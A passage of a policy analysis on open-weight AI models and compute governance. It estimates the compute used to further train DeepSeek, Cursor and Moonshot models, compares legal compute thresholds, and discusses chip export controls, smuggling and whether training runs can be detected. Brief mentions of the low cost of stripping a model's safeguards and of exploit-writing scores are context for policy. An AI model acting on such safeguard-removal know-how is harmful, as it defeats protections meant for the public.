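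R1's scores also suggest that the ceilings Zhang and colleagues found for academic knowledge are too low for models that reason at length. R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 75.9% for V3 and 64.4% for the base model.

Removing safeguards is still much cheaper than adding an ability, even for a recent model. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

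### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its commercial model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot described this use as part of an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's research team describes how it trained the model. The team first continued pre-training on a large amount of text, mostly code, then extended the length of text the model could handle, and then fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. The team then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that closely imitated how customers use Cursor.

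To see whether the extra pre-training was worthwhile, the team ran a smaller experiment on an open Qwen coding model. They continued the model's pre-training with three amounts of compute, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. A builder who skips the expensive extra pre-training may therefore gain less from reinforcement learning.

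| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% (Moonshot reports 50.8%) | 61.7% | 66.5% (OpenAI reports 75.1%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (Moonshot reports 73.0%) | 73.7% | 76.8% |

The improvement looks largest on CursorBench, partly because that test closely resembles the training. Cursor built the test from its own engineers' coding sessions and trained Composer 2 inside the same software that runs it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 barely beats the score Moonshot reports for the original model. Scores on Terminal-Bench, a public test of using a computer's command line, suggest a real gain of 11 to 14 points.

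Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Cursor measured both the average result and the best of several attempts, and both improved during training. This suggests Composer 2 learned to solve some problems that Kimi K2.5 would have failed even with several tries, though Cursor again used its own tasks.

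Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes its gains partly to 25 times as many synthetic tasks. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it scored 63.2% on CursorBench, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. At least on its own test, Cursor had almost matched the best closed models in its speciality without pre-training the underlying model.

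### Counting Composer's compute twice

Turning the base model into Composer 2 took a lot of compute. Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the total came from the base model (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total, according to *Model Drop* (2026).

These shares give rough totals if the base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the figure implied by *Kimi K2*. The true totals may be higher because Kimi K2.5 is a later version of K2.

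| | Composer 2 (FLOP) | Composer 2.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the base | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Added by Cursor | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Total including the base | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Composer 2 is just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only the added training counts, and just above it if the base model's training counts too. Composer 2.5 is above the threshold either way. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and chips, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $20 million.

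The answer also depends on what Robinson meant by compute. If he was comparing chip time, the number of operations could be much lower, because chips often sit idle during reinforcement learning. Suppose Cursor's chips achieved 10% of their peak speed and Moonshot's achieved 25%. With three times the chip time, Cursor would then have performed only 1.2 times as many operations as Moonshot, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the base model, the total would be 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

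Either way, Composer added far more compute relative to pre-training than R1-Zero did. A small amount of reinforcement learning was enough to make a base model reason well about mathematics, but competing with the best commercial coding agents apparently took more compute than the original pre-training. This supports the claim that large runs remain necessary, though a commercial model has to be fast, pleasant and reliable for many customers, and someone seeking one dangerous ability could do without most of that.

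### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 in about three months. It trained the new model by reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once and reports that each increase in compute gave "stable, predictable returns". Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compares Artificial Analysis's test results for the two models.

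| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 23% | 25% |

The model improved far more at carrying out tasks than at answering hard questions. A rise from 13% to 67% may overstate how much its underlying skill grew, because a model can fail long tasks by repeating one mistake, which training then corrects. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 56% to 61%.

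Even so, a rise from 44 to 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index is a large gain for a model with the same number of parameters, and it moved an open model past OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index.

The amount of compute used for the improvement is unknown. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement gives no details of training data or compute, so outsiders cannot tell which change produced which gain. NVIDIA also lists the size of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed.

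The other cases give only a very wide range. If Kimi K3 took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, further training on it would take at least 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the upper limit of R1-Zero's share, and up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Composer 2's share. A small company could afford the lower figure, while the upper one would exceed most estimates of the compute used for any open model so far.

It is also less certain than it first appears that outsiders could have repeated the work from the published weights. Maier reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from reinforcement learning and from the mid-training before it, which uses more general text. Moonshot may therefore have restarted from an intermediate version of Kimi K3 rather than the finished model it published. An outsider could still train the finished model, but might have to spend more to get the same result.

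### Starting from a narrow model

All of these projects started from general models or close descendants of them. To test a policy of opening only narrow models, an experiment would have to take a model that was narrow from the start, train it further, and measure its general ability before and after. None of the experiments described here does that, so their evidence about such a policy is indirect.

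The closest comparison comes from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the 7-billion-parameter model was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics. Another model of similar size was built on Llama, a general model. After training on the same examples, both scored 49% on GPQA-Diamond, and the Qwen-based model scored only two points lower on LiveCodeBench.

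A specialist was therefore almost as good a starting point for science questions and programming as a generalist. But Alibaba had made Qwen2.5-Math by training a general Qwen model further on mathematics, so the specialist probably still had much of the general model's knowledge. DeepSeek's tables also give no science or programming scores for the specialist before distillation, so they don't show how much the distillation added.

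This supports Aguirre's worry about specialists built on general models. If Cursor published Composer 2 as a narrow coding model, people would be downloading a modified Kimi K2.5. Cursor's tests cover only coding, so they do not show how much of Kimi's general ability survived. Someone could try to restore any that was lost by training Composer 2 on a general model's answers.

A developer might try to make an open model safer by removing training data that teaches a dangerous skill. Moonshot did this for hacking, and Maier reports the results of a Moonshot test in which models write working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version trained without it solved 81.0%, so the model had evidently learned most of what it needed from general coding data.

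Developers can also combine specialist models. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes training five expert models separately and then distilling them into one. Four of the experts covered software engineering, web design, command-line work and web search, and the fifth was a generalist. The combined model scored 79.6% on a well-known test of software repairs, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The result shows that specialists' skills can be merged without much loss, but not that narrow models can be combined into a general one.

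A model like AlphaFold 2 would be a much worse starting point, and starting from scratch would probably be easier. AlphaFold 2 has fewer parameters than DeepSeek's smallest student, which had already learned language and still did poorly outside mathematics.

If every open model were of that kind, anyone who wanted a general model would need the compute to train the base model as well as to improve it. The table gives estimates of how much more compute each of the earlier projects would have needed in that case.

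| Project | Added compute (FLOP) | Compute for the base (FLOP) | Increase if the builder also had to train the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10²⁰ per pass | 7 × 10²⁴ (as for Qwen3-32B) | More than 8,000-fold |
| R1-Zero | At most 8 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | At least 40-fold |
| Composer 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3-fold |
| Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2-fold |

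Closing the general tier would thus severely hinder people with a few dozen chips but only slightly hinder a company like Cursor. Cursor is already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model that is already public, is a much better starting point than any of the bases in the table. After a ban on new releases, small builders could keep improving it cheaply through distillation, which means training it on closed models' answers, for as long as companies sell those answers.

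## Whether large training runs can be seen and stopped

To stop a large training run, a government has to detect it, measure its compute, have legal authority over the developer, and make the developer comply. Success at one step does not guarantee the next. Satellite images can show a foreign government where a company has built a data centre, for example, but not what its chips are computing, and locating the data centre does not give that government the power to switch the chips off.

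### What the thresholds trigger

Current laws require developers whose models exceed a compute threshold to report on them and manage risks, while the two proposals would ban some training runs. The last column shows how many H100s would be needed to reach each threshold in 90 days, at the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it | H100s for 90 days |
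|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, further training of older models | 10²³ | Ban | 13 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban | 130 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | 1,300 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | 13,000 |
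| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | 13,000 |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Ban | 130,000 |

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training. The European Commission can fine developers and require them to withdraw a model from the European market, but by then the training is usually over.

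The draft treaty would also require developers to declare runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and owners to register any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s. Without a register, inspectors would be unlikely to find a run that needs only 13 chips.

### Compute added to an existing model

The EU and California both count more than pre-training compute. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to train a model before release, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. California counts the compute for the original training run plus any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by a later developer.

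Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model was above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the cutoff is a third of that threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

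Cursor would probably meet the one-third test with Composer 2, because it added about three times the compute used to train the base model. Someone repeating DeepSeek's R1-Zero project would not meet it, because that project used at most 2.4% of its base model's compute. California's law would cover neither, because even Composer 2's total compute is about an eighth of the law's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

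The two methods also treat large base models in opposite ways. Under the EU's test, the more compute the original developer used, the more someone else can add before any duties apply. If Kimi K3 took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add 3 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what 400 to 900 H100s could do in 90 days. Under California's law, a larger base model leaves less room below the threshold. California's approach makes more sense for open models, because the danger depends on what the finished model can do, regardless of who paid for the training.

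### Where the largest open models fall

Several open models are above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's list of large models, last revised in mid-2025, puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8 × 10²⁵. Kimi K3 is probably at or above the threshold too, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are below it.

None of these reached half of the threshold in California and New York, so neither state's law would have covered them, but the draft treaty would have banned them all. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's closed model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Aguirre's limit.

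### Finding the building and measuring the run

Outsiders can find large data centres even in countries that do not cooperate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. The centre has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts its capacity at only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to check compliance with future agreements.

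These methods measure how much computing a site could do. If its chips trained as efficiently as H100s, the Inner Mongolia site could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day and a half. Huawei's chips may well be slower, but even at a third of that speed the job would take less than five days. A developer training a model the size of Kimi K3 over three months would need only 2 to 3% of the site. An analyst looking at the roof could not tell whether that run was happening.

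A run's compute is also hard to measure after the model comes out. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. For many closed models, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, when the model had taken 7.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models.

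Regulators therefore depend on what developers tell them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) lists what useful disclosure would include: compute across all stages of training to one significant figure, the number, type and supplier of the chips, and the time taken. An outsider could use these details to check whether the chips could have performed the stated number of operations in that time.

### Controls on chips

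The United States has no authority over a developer in Beijing, but it can regulate companies that sell American chips. It changed its policy on those sales several times in 2026.

In January, a Federal Register rule let officials consider licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, though the records list them as approved but not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Some approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have Chinese military backing (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*,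 2026).

On 17 November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) describes this as the company's own decision, which future managers could reverse.

Many restricted chips had reached China by then. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is much firmer than the upper end. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also cites trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia.

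Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was legal until November. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese company. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure and may not track it.

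Other chips went to Chinese companies' operations overseas. An industry source told Reuters that these operations may have received hundreds of thousands of chips while the rules were unclear, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, confirmed that such sales needed a licence. It did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

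### The November rule on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security went further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

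Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' peak speed, which is about 760 H100s. At the rate used above, 760 H100s could repeat Kimi K2's pre-training in about a month and a half, but a run the size of Kimi K3's would take five to ten months. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the limit.

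The rule could therefore make it much harder to train large models on rented chips. It does not cover chips made in China, and it cannot retrieve smuggled ones. It is too new to judge, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and every Chinese model discussed here came out before the rule took effect.

Enforcement is slow compared with training. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for possible chip diversion. Agents made an on-site check in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, members of Congress were still asking whether officials had halted the Commerce inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A developer could finish several large training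 runs in that time.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce even its existing policies unless sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are. The November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to make these checks, so its success depends largely on how honestly and carefully they do so.

### Kimi K3 as a test

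Moonshot was already well known as a serious developer. The Beijing company had published Kimi K2, and it announced Kimi K3 before releasing the weights. British and American officials tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before publication, but they could not stop Moonshot from training or publishing it.

Chip controls did not prevent Moonshot's training run, though Chinese developers' complaints about chips suggest that the controls may have made it smaller or later than Moonshot wanted. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the launch, Moonshot's disclosures suggest that the company used Nvidia chips made for export and chips from another, unnamed supplier.

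Washington had few options left after Kimi K3 launched. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists three questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict open Chinese models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. No answer to these questions would have stopped Kimi K3's training.

The EU has some legal authority over a foreign developer that offers its model in Europe. If Kimi K3 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Moonshot would have to notify the Commission and run safety tests. But if Moonshot ignored an order, European officials could punish it only through its business in Europe, and people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

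Tracing those copies would be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare open Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Workers could find a radio on a tower and remove it, but people can download a model, change and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

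### Whether an agreement would help

China's government has authority over Moonshot that foreign regulators lack, so an agreement that included China could have stopped Kimi K3. It is less clear whether Beijing would want to. The two House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which gives Beijing a reason to encourage such releases. They also say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If so, its interests may already be moving closer to those of governments that want to keep strong models closed.

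A treaty's compute limit would matter as much as which countries sign it. Kimi K3's estimated training compute is ten to twenty times the draft treaty's limit for new models, so a government enforcing the treaty would have had to stop the run. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed it. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might have required only a slightly smaller run, and developers would soon have been able to reach the same ability within that limit, because the compute needed keeps falling.

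The parties would also have to agree on how many chips exist. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about a thousand times what someone needs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That much uncertainty would prevent an American inspector from confirming a Chinese declaration. China's government may know far more than outsiders do, since most of the smuggled chips are presumably in data centres that buy a lot of electricity. An agreement could give inspectors access to those sites, which would allow a much better count than court records do.

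Even a strict agreement would come too late to remove Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from circulation. Governments could stop larger successors, but they would still have to find people using small clusters to improve existing copies. Scher and colleagues wrote the 10²³ limit to address that problem, and it is the hardest limit in the table to enforce.

### Reinforcement learning and use

Thresholds were easiest to apply when a developer did almost all its computing in one pre-training run. Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of that computing. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Moonshot ran Kimi K3's reinforcement learning inside 51 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model practised tasks.

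Other companies can then add more training. By late August 2026, Applied Compute was offering customers further training of all of Kimi K3, including reinforcement learning (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*).

The EU and California already count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, but the total can be hard to work out. A company that starts from Kimi K3 cannot calculate the model's total compute precisely, because Moonshot has not published how much it used. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating answers, which the same chips do when they serve customers, so a record of how busy a data centre has been would not distinguish the two.

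A larger gap is that none of the laws' training thresholds counts the computing used to run a model after training, even when that use is heavy. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips move data faster as well as calculate faster, so a limit based only on operations understates how much more work agents can do.

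Aguirre's proposal would address this by also capping a running system at 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. This could stop a company from running one enormous system, but it would not affect someone who wanted a few good answers from a downloaded model.

### Training across many sites

A developer can also spread one run across several places. Large companies already train models across more than one of their own data centres. Public projects have trained working language models by pooling computers over the internet, though with far less compute than the largest runs.

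A very large run can still be seen when it is spread out. A run that needs 130,000 H100s for three months would still need several large sites, each with its own buildings and power supply, and fast links between them. The November rule also counts data centres together against the limit if they are linked to share work. The objection is much stronger for low thresholds, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs so few chips that inspectors could overlook it even at a single site.

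### Watching data centres or companies instead

Governments could monitor total computing capacity instead of individual training runs, since a data centre is easier to find than a run. A limit on a data centre covers pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and model use, so officials would not have to decide where one stops and another starts. The November rule already works this way.

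The main drawback is that regulators can't tell from capacity what the computers are used for. Z.ai's computers were processing trillions of tokens a day for customers in April 2026, and a limit on total capacity would treat that work the same as training a more dangerous model. The US agency ran into this problem with the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social networks. It exempted them from the November rule but had to attach conditions on reporting and customer checks, so it again needs to know what the chips are doing.

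Monitoring a company's whole budget would also catch the experiments that a threshold for single runs misses, which account for most R&D compute spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of five leading developers, and publicly traded companies must publish accounts. A regulator could demand more exact figures from developers and cloud companies.

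A budget threshold would have to be fairly low to include the developers of open models. A threshold of $500 million would have missed both Z.ai, at $216 million, and MiniMax, at $141 million. A threshold of $100 million would have included both, but not a group with a few dozen chips and a copy of someone else's model.

Capacity limits and thresholds for single runs work better together. A regulator could use capacity to decide which sites to inspect, then require records of the runs at those sites. For developers at the frontier, this seems workable within a country and possible under an international agreement. Limits of either kind would do little about small projects that start from open weights.

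### If only narrow models were open

Opening only narrow models would make small projects less of a problem in the long run, because newcomers would have no general model to build on. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch would take about 1,300 H100s for 90 days, a project much easier for officials to find than the 13 H100s needed over the same period to add 1% more training compute to a published model of that size.

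But the policy would also require control over publication, and uploading a file takes no large data centre. A government could punish a domestic company for publishing a general model, but not a foreign company. An American ban would have applied to Amazon's Ergo but not to Kimi K3. The United States might have used export controls to keep models closed, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removes the control category for model weights.

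A country could ban its companies from using foreign general models. The House committees found that much of the American economy's use of open Chinese models was already hard to track, so officials would struggle to enforce such a ban.
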